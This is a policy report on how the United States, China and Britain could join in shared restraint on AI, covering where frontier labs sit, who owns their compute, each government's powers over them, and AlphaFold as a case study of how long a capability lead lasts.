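# AI restraint between the United States, China and the United Kingdom: national incentives and the part played by the labs each country hosts

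## What shared restraint would cover, and where the leading AI labs are

Shared restraint on artificial intelligence means that two or more states jointly accept limits on developing, releasing or using advanced AI. Governments and researchers have proposed versions that range from requiring states to warn one another of accidents to halting development completely. Any version would mainly bind the countries that host a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A ban on building the most capable systems, for example, would change little in a country where nobody builds them.

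By any measure, the United States and China would have to agree to shared restraint. The United Kingdom is a harder case, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A lab gives its government bargaining power only if the government can credibly grant or withhold something that another state wants. That depends on how much authority the government has over the lab's head office, shareholders, researchers and computers.

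### Five levels of restraint

The least demanding level is an incident alert, in which a state that learns of a serious accident or theft involving an advanced model tells the others. Some American states already require something similar of companies. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay from a security-policy centre in Geneva, cites California's SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which requires notification within about 72 hours. California's reportable incidents include the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, so a theft in San Francisco quickly concerns other countries too.

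A limit on use prohibits certain uses of a model without restricting the model itself. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Testing before release starts to affect a lab's timetable. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before its public release. In China, according to GCSP, the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia have written a framework that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. For two national schemes to become shared restraint, each government would also have to see the other's results or have some reason to believe them.

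Limits on training go further, because they stop a model from coming into existence. The natural thing to limit is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. South Korea's AI law and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, both use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs, the arithmetic operations in a training run, to identify systems that deserve extra scrutiny. Neither forbids training runs above that size, whereas a training limit would make such a threshold the maximum.

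Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of peak, 100,000 of them would reach a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which could do the same work in about four hours if they could all be connected. A ceiling at 10²⁶ would therefore require monitoring a great many data centres.

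The most expensive level is a verified pause: every party stops training more capable systems, and each can check that the others have stopped. One could picture inspectors counting chips at every large data centre and reading the power meters. Verification, the means by which parties check on each other, carries most of the weight here. The fear is a breakout, a secret advance by one party while the others hold still. A state can live with that risk if its response window, the time it has to act before the advantage becomes decisive, is long enough. Calls for a pause usually aim at superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. (The Trump administration, confusingly, uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.)

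The more states give up under a measure, the more of them need to sign it. Washington and Beijing could run an alert line by themselves and both gain from it. But labs could evade a training limit by moving the run to a third country, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers. Taiwan has no frontier lab, but its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Still, an agreement has to start with the states where the labs are.

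### Headquarters, owners, researchers and machines

A host state is a country where a frontier lab has its headquarters or main research staff, whoever owns the lab. The United States is clearly the host state for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. All five have their headquarters and most of their researchers there, and their owners are mostly American.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The top labs do not use most of the world's AI compute either, although Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* shows Anthropic and OpenAI adding compute faster than the world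 as a whole. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor guide to the share its labs are training on.

China has more leading labs. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou; Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu are in Beijing; Tencent, in Shenzhen, and MiniMax, in Shanghai, are not far behind. They are mostly Chinese-owned, with some foreign investment. Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and international investors hold a large part of ByteDance. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund. The labs' researchers work mainly in mainland China. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and which neither the developer nor the Chinese government can later recall.

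In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as level with a group of rich democracies on AI models, ahead on energy, and behind on semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. The very best models are still American, so the United States is the leader (the state whose labs are ahead in capability) and China is the follower (the state catching up).

Compute is China's weak point, in large part because of export controls, the government rules on which chips, tools or models may go abroad. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Chinese firms are nonetheless trying to manage with domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators.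 Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

Chinese labs also use chips outside China, which an inspector counting only the chips in China would miss. According to Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling, American rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips in foreign data centres, subject to sanctions screening and restrictions on end use. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on the export rules of January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

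### DeepMind, a London lab with an American owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, for £400 million according to one press report and more than $500 million according to another. DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason for selling. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, found almost no political reaction to the sale. The British government made no formal statement, and Parliament mentioned the company only once that year, in a Lords debate several months later. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth, who went on to chair the government's AI Security Institute, asked whether ministers should have blocked the deal and whether Britain might buy the lab back.

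DeepMind remained a separate entity inside Google for some years. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The headquarters and the chief executive, Hassabis, stayed in London.

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini had moved too. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reads the reshuffle as a transfer of power out of London. Google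 says Hassabis chose to return to science. Both can be true, and in either case a British minister faces the same practical result, because the person who decides what happens to Gemini works in California.

DeepMind's staff are also spread out. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates that 56.1 per cent of the workforce is in North America and 25.8 per cent in Northern Europe, which in statistics usually includes Britain. These figures include sales and finance staff, so London's share of the researchers could well be higher. Google is staying in London, and planned to start moving DeepMind and other teams into a new eleven-storey building at King's Cross in the summer of 2026, according to BIG's *Google names new London headquarters ‘Platform 37’* (2026).

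DeepMind's position in the European market for AI talent has weakened sharply, though. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites figures from the firm Zeki Data showing that DeepMind made 49 per cent of hires in research and advanced engineering across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Of those who left the lab in the past twelve months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

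Shehadi reports in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that Anthropic has announced London offices for 800 employees and that OpenAI said it would double its London staff of 200. City AM reports that OpenAI, which has about 30 researchers in London, plans to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. AI staff may well stay in Britain while more of them work for companies based in San Francisco.

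Google DeepMind tells job applicants that its models train on Google's infrastructure, which is built on chips that Google designs. Google owns those chips wherever they are located.

### Who has the compute

The most recent national shares come from customs records and domestic production data, which Epoch AI began publishing in October 2026. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are by location, while the five American companies' 71 per cent is by ownership, and its closeness to the US share is a coincidence.

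China's share is smaller when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearly 4 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million, and including it would raise China's share to about 9 per cent.

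Britain's share of computing power is small on every measure and hard to estimate precisely. UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025) puts it at 3 per cent of the global total, citing the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calls the British role in AI supercomputers marginal, based on data that cover an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. It also cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. This applies to all three countries.

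| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and others | Google DeepMind |
| Owners | Mostly American | Mostly Chinese, some foreign shareholders | Alphabet, an American company |
| Research staff | Mostly at home, with growing London offices | Mostly at home | Part of DeepMind's staff; London offices of American labs |
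| AI compute in the country | 72% of the world total since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 10% since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 3% in 2025, on a different measure (UKTN) |

### Why Britain is in the comparison at all

As of December 2026, no British-owned company has a general-purpose model at the frontier. The best-funded candidate is Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that David Silver founded after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Nolan reports that it raised a seed round of $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. A smaller company, Cosine, has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others for a model it wants to train on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Neither company yet has a general model comparable to Gemini or the leading Chinese models. In September 2026, British technology executives asked the government to invest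 £20 billion in sovereign AI and warned that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* places Britain among the middle powers, states that lack the capacity of the United States and China but still want a say in how AI develops. Unlike the others, Britain has the headquarters of a frontier lab, DeepMind, and much of its scientific standing depends on that lab. The AI Now Institute notes that excluding DeepMind cuts the British share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent.

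Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Any agreement that includes testing or verification would need people who can do that work, and AISI could supply some of them even if Britain owned no frontier models. The government seems to want ready access to that expertise, since in September 2026 it made Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

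Britain is also useful to the comparison because it separates factors that coincide in the United States and China. In those countries, the headquarters, the owners and most of the researchers are in the same place, so it is hard to tell which of them gives a government its influence. Britain has DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers, but neither its owner nor much of the compute. When Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, set out the case for AI sovereignty in April 2026, she said the aim was "greater control and greater leverage over the issues that matter most". How much control or leverage Britain gets from DeepMind depends first on what the British government can make the company do.

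## What control a government has over the labs on its soil

If the United States offered China a deal in which neither country trains a model above an agreed size, China would want to know whether the American government could make American labs comply. The government would have to be able to detect a forbidden training run, stop it even if the company objected, and keep the company from moving the work abroad. A lab that can copy its weights to a data centre in another country can carry on there after a short delay. A government needs all three abilities to have something to bargain with, because if it lacks any one of them, the other side would be making concessions in return for a promise that the lab is free to break.

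A lab's location matters because a government can enforce its orders most easily inside its own borders. Officials can serve papers on a head office, and police can enter a data centre. But a lab's managers, researchers, model weights and chips may not all be in the same country.

### What Washington gets to see

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up voluntary early government access to frontier models. Agencies measure the hacking ability of AI models in classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials may help to choose. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but the order does not require anyone to report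 a training run.

In 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump rescinded it on the day he returned to office. The US government therefore has a weaker right to information about training than it had in 2024.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The worry about criteria seems well founded, because the order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it.

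### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

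The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the directive, though both agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic complied with the directive, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

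On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

The American government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening, and very few officials need to be involved. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

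### The legal basis, and where it is weak

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Such letters are routine in the chip trade with China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions on which the letter rested. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Another, in the Commerce Department's regulations, allows it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

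The second provision fits badly because it concerns particular countries, whereas the letter required a licence for every foreigner, regardless of nationality or occupation.

A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, someone who types a prompt into Fable never sees its weights or code, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry has relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law,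 which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival lab asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreigners can extract a model's abilities that way, giving them access to it starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument. With effort, engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

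On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and the legal question remained open.

The weakest part of the legal case matters least for an international agreement, though. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, since they are the actual technology. No standing rule covers them, because the Trump administration rescinded Biden's control on model weights in May 2025, but the government could restore one overnight with another letter. Washington therefore has stronger legal grounds for stopping an American lab from sending its weights abroad than for cutting off the lab's foreign customers.

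Neither provision gives the department direct control over training, because export law governs transfers. A company that trained a model on American chips with American staff, and gave no foreigner access to it, would not have exported anything.

### Is it licensing?

The June order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that a licensing system exists anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, applies the term to a framework that the administration has finished but not released. He expands the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he accepts that no single step amounts to licensing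 but holds that together they do, because the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and settles when the public may have a model.

His best evidence concerns OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

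People with quite different politics agree with Conner. By late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used almost the same words in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) and predicted something more burdensome than Biden's rules.

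The main legal objection is that a president cannot create a licensing system alone. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that would support one, and expects that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without one. That is probably right about a formal scheme that a company challenged, but the objection has less force against requests that companies accept because they fear the alternative. "Licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI went through, even though the arrangement has no published criteria, duty to apply or route of appeal.

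Other governments cannot read the American rules, and the next president could drop them without a vote in Congress. Washington has shown that it can hold back a release, but in a negotiation it would find it harder to promise to keep doing so.

### China: broad powers, seldom explained

The clearest recent case in China is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Manus was Chinese but moved to Singapore in June 2025, and in December it announced that it was joining Meta. On paper, neither party to the deal was Chinese. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* describes a buyer incorporated in Delaware and a seller registered in Singapore.

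China's Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the Manus acquisition on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced a ban on the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026).

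The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it named the Manus "project" rather than any company, apparently so that it would reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration. The order most likely rested on security-review rules for foreign investment that took effect in 2021, and Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes it was the first publicly reported use of those rules to ban a foreign purchase in Chinese AI. Such decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law, so Meta could not challenge the order in court. By June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). Manus resumed operating independently in August.

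The Manus case bears directly on whether a company can escape its government's control by moving abroad. Manus had changed its country of registration and found one of the richest buyers in the world, and Beijing still got the company back by cancelling the sale. However, Manus is not a frontier lab, and cancelling a sale is different from halting a training run.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or be detained there. The Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had handed their passports to the company. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many researchers the limits cover. Even loose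 limits would make it difficult for a Chinese lab to move its team abroad quickly.

Beijing also decides which AI products reach the Chinese public. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In an opinion piece, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls this a veto over which AI products citizens may use. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not automatically give the state visibility into a training run.

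Much of the state's influence over labs never appears in a published rule. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing could presumably stop a training run in the same way, though there is no public record of it doing so. A foreign government might have trouble finding out whether such an instruction had been given, let alone whether the lab had obeyed it.

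### Britain: a law that came too late and a memorandum that does not bind

Seven years after Google bought DeepMind, Britain passed the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows ministers to examine a takeover on security grounds, attach conditions to it, block it or order the buyer to sell. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government in advance.

The Act lets ministers examine past deals, but only those completed on or after 12 November 2020, the day after the bill went to Parliament. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86 per cent of a Newport factory it had bought in July 2021, before the Act was in force. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, almost seven years too early for ministers to examine the deal under the Act.

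The Act could still apply to a new transaction. Ministers could intervene if Google sold DeepMind, and in some sales and licences of intellectual property, as they did in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Beijing company. It is less clear whether they could intervene if code or weights were moved from DeepMind's London offices to Google's in California. The Act can apply to transfers within a corporate group, but only where the recipient gains some control that it did not have before, and Google may well have held every relevant right for years.

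Britain has an agreement with Google DeepMind in place of legal power. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December, runs for 36 months. Google DeepMind agrees to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on topics including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The text does not define "priority", set a date by which AISI must receive a model, or provide for delaying a release if AISI finds something alarming.

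The memorandum's general terms weaken it further. It is voluntary and not legally binding. Taking part can neither help nor harm Google DeepMind's bids for government contracts, so ministers have given up an obvious way to reward cooperation. The other party is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Hassabis signed for it as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he left eight months later.

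The limits of voluntary access became clearer in 2026. In its June statement, Anthropic named AISI among the bodies that had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company declined in September to submit its next Mythos model to AISI before release, although it had given similar American organisations access. Google has signed a memorandum and may submit its models, but AISI could not compel it to.

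American policy could also limit other governments' access to models. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the June order provides for Washington to see covered models before anyone else. After users in allied countries lost access without warning in the June shutdown, a University of Surrey paper advised Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

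### If each government ordered a halt tomorrow

Imagine that on the same morning Washington, Beijing and London each order a lab to stop a training run that is under way.

In the American case, suppose the letter goes to Anthropic in San Francisco. The Commerce Department could forbid the company to send the weights abroad and could bar its foreign employees from working on them. Losing those employees' work would hurt, since frontier labs depend heavily on foreign researchers, but American staff could continue the training run. The president would need some other power to halt the run outright, and it is unclear whether he has one. The Center for American Progress, which is critical of this administration, wants Congress to consider creating a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

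Most frontier developers rent their chips, so the government could instead send the order to the company that owns the data centre. Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic and is one of its largest investors. If Amazon is also the partner that took the jailbreak to officials, as reported, it might comply without much pressure.

If Anthropic objected, it could sue, as it has before. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. In August a federal judge in California found the label to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a parallel case, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The California ruling came about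 six months after the designation, so a halt of a few weeks would probably be over before a judge ruled on it, as the export controls were. A pause of several years would need an act of Congress.

The Chinese order might go to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, perhaps by formal notice or telephone call. If the training run uses chips in China, officials can inspect the site. If it uses rented chips in Malaysia, they have authority over the customer but not the data centre, and a lab whose founders and staff live in China has strong reason to stop the run itself. An owner who objected would be in a worse position than Meta was over Manus, since Meta had its people and money outside the country. The order would not affect any open weights the lab had already published, which developers elsewhere could continue to train.

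Neither the 2021 Act nor the memorandum gives British ministers the power to halt a training run. Parliament could create that power quickly, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, but it would apply to people and machines in Britain. An order would go to Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, where researchers might stop work to comply with the law. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the development of Gemini, is in California. The chips belong to Google, most of whose data centres are in the United States, and the weights are presumably stored near the chips. Google could therefore continue the run from Mountain View and would have little need to challenge the order in court.

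The US government has more power over DeepMind's London staff than the British government has over the training run. Lutnick's letter covered foreign employees wherever they worked, and the US definition of a foreign person also includes companies incorporated abroad. A similar letter to Google would bar most of DeepMind's London researchers from accessing Gemini until the Commerce Department granted a licence.

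## Protein-structure prediction as a test case: what a capability gives its host country

British ministers have little legal power over Google DeepMind, but Britain might still gain some bargaining power from what DeepMind's researchers can do. The obvious example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind developed it in London, and in 2020 AlphaFold beat every rival by a wide margin. Six years later, we can see how long that advantage lasted and who benefited.

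### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, can take months or years. The prediction problem is to calculate the shape from that order.

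One approach is to simulate the physical forces on the chain. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, notes that this becomes intractable even for proteins of moderate size. *Starting at Go* describes a shortcut that uses evolution. Related species have versions of the same protein with similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other, even if they are far apart along the chain. A researcher can line up many related sequences, look for positions that vary together, and guess that they touch.

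AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts from such an alignment, along with known structures of similar proteins if any exist. As *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* outlines, a neural network called the Evoformer estimates which amino acids are close together, and a structure module then places them in space. The system refines the answer by feeding its output back in as input three times. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists around the world have contributed since 1971.

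### The 2020 contest

Every two years, research groups test their methods in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers typically send out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Entrants therefore cannot look up the answers, and they have three weeks to return their predictions.

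The main measure of a prediction's accuracy is the GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that assessors compare the prediction with the real structure and find the percentage of amino acids, each represented by one carbon atom, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. They then average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent of its amino acids within those distances would score about 84.

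AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts that score in the range of experimental structures. One assessor said its developers had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

The overall ranking used z-scores, which measure how far each entrant was above or below the average. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. The runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington in Seattle, had 92.1. AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other entrant, but the scores don't mean it was 2.6 times as accurate, because z-scores only compare entrants with one another.

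### What DeepMind gave away and what it kept

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code in July 2021. That month it also opened the free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* with EMBL-EBI, a bioinformatics institute near Cambridge. The database now offers more than 260 million predicted structures, which both companies and academics may use. EMBL-EBI is in Britain but belongs to an intergovernmental organisation, so British ministers could not close the database on their own.

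DeepMind put tighter limits on AlphaFold 3, which it announced with its sister company Isomorphic Labs in May 2024. This version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, which makes it more valuable to drug companies. At first DeepMind offered only a web server with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. After scientists protested, it released the code that November and let academics apply for the model weights. The terms still forbid commercial use and training other models on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

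Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet formed out of DeepMind in 2021, does the commercial work. It has its headquarters in London, and Demis Hassabis is its chief executive. In February 2026 the company announced IsoDDE, a proprietary drug design engine that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how drugs bind to proteins. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total from three funding rounds at $7.7 billion, including $5 billion in November 2026. The company has yet to put a drug into clinical trials.

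The British state owns a small stake in Isomorphic Labs. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reports that Britain's Sovereign AI fund joined the $2.1 billion round in May, alongside state-backed investors from Abu Dhabi and Singapore. The UK Government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* does not disclose the amount but gives the fund's typical investment as £1–10 million. Even £10 million would have been well under 1 per cent of the round, so the stake is unlikely to give Britain much say in what Isomorphic does.

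### How long the lead lasted

Baker's group took less than eight months to respond to AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. The group worked largely from what DeepMind had outlined after the contest, and published its paper on the same day in July 2021 as DeepMind's own.

For the first six months, AlphaFold 3's rivals had a detailed paper but no code. The table shows how long some of them took. *Beyond AlphaFold 3* (Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues, 2026) independently tested several models on 200 complexes of an antibody and its target, and the last column shows how many of each model's predictions were of at least acceptable quality.

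| Model | Released | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 0 | 53.5% |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 4 | Not tested |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | Not tested |
| Protenix | January 2025 | 8 | Not tested |
| Protenix-v2 | April 2026 | 23 | 60.5% |
| ESMFold2 | By May 2026 | 24 | 54.0% |
| OpenDDE | By July 2026 | 26 | 64.0% |

The American copies of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 from the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery and Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came first. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* calls Boltz-1 the first open-source model to reach AlphaFold 3's accuracy and be fully available for commercial use. The developers' own paper, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, found that most differences from AlphaFold 3 were within the margin of error.

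Tests by people other than the developers were less favourable to Boltz-1 and Chai-1. On drug-binding targets from the 2024 CASP contest, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.80 out of 1 and Boltz-1 scored 0.52, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found AlphaFold 3 generally better than both models at modelling antibodies and immune receptors. So a follower could get a usable substitute within months, but it was worse for some of the work that drug companies care about.

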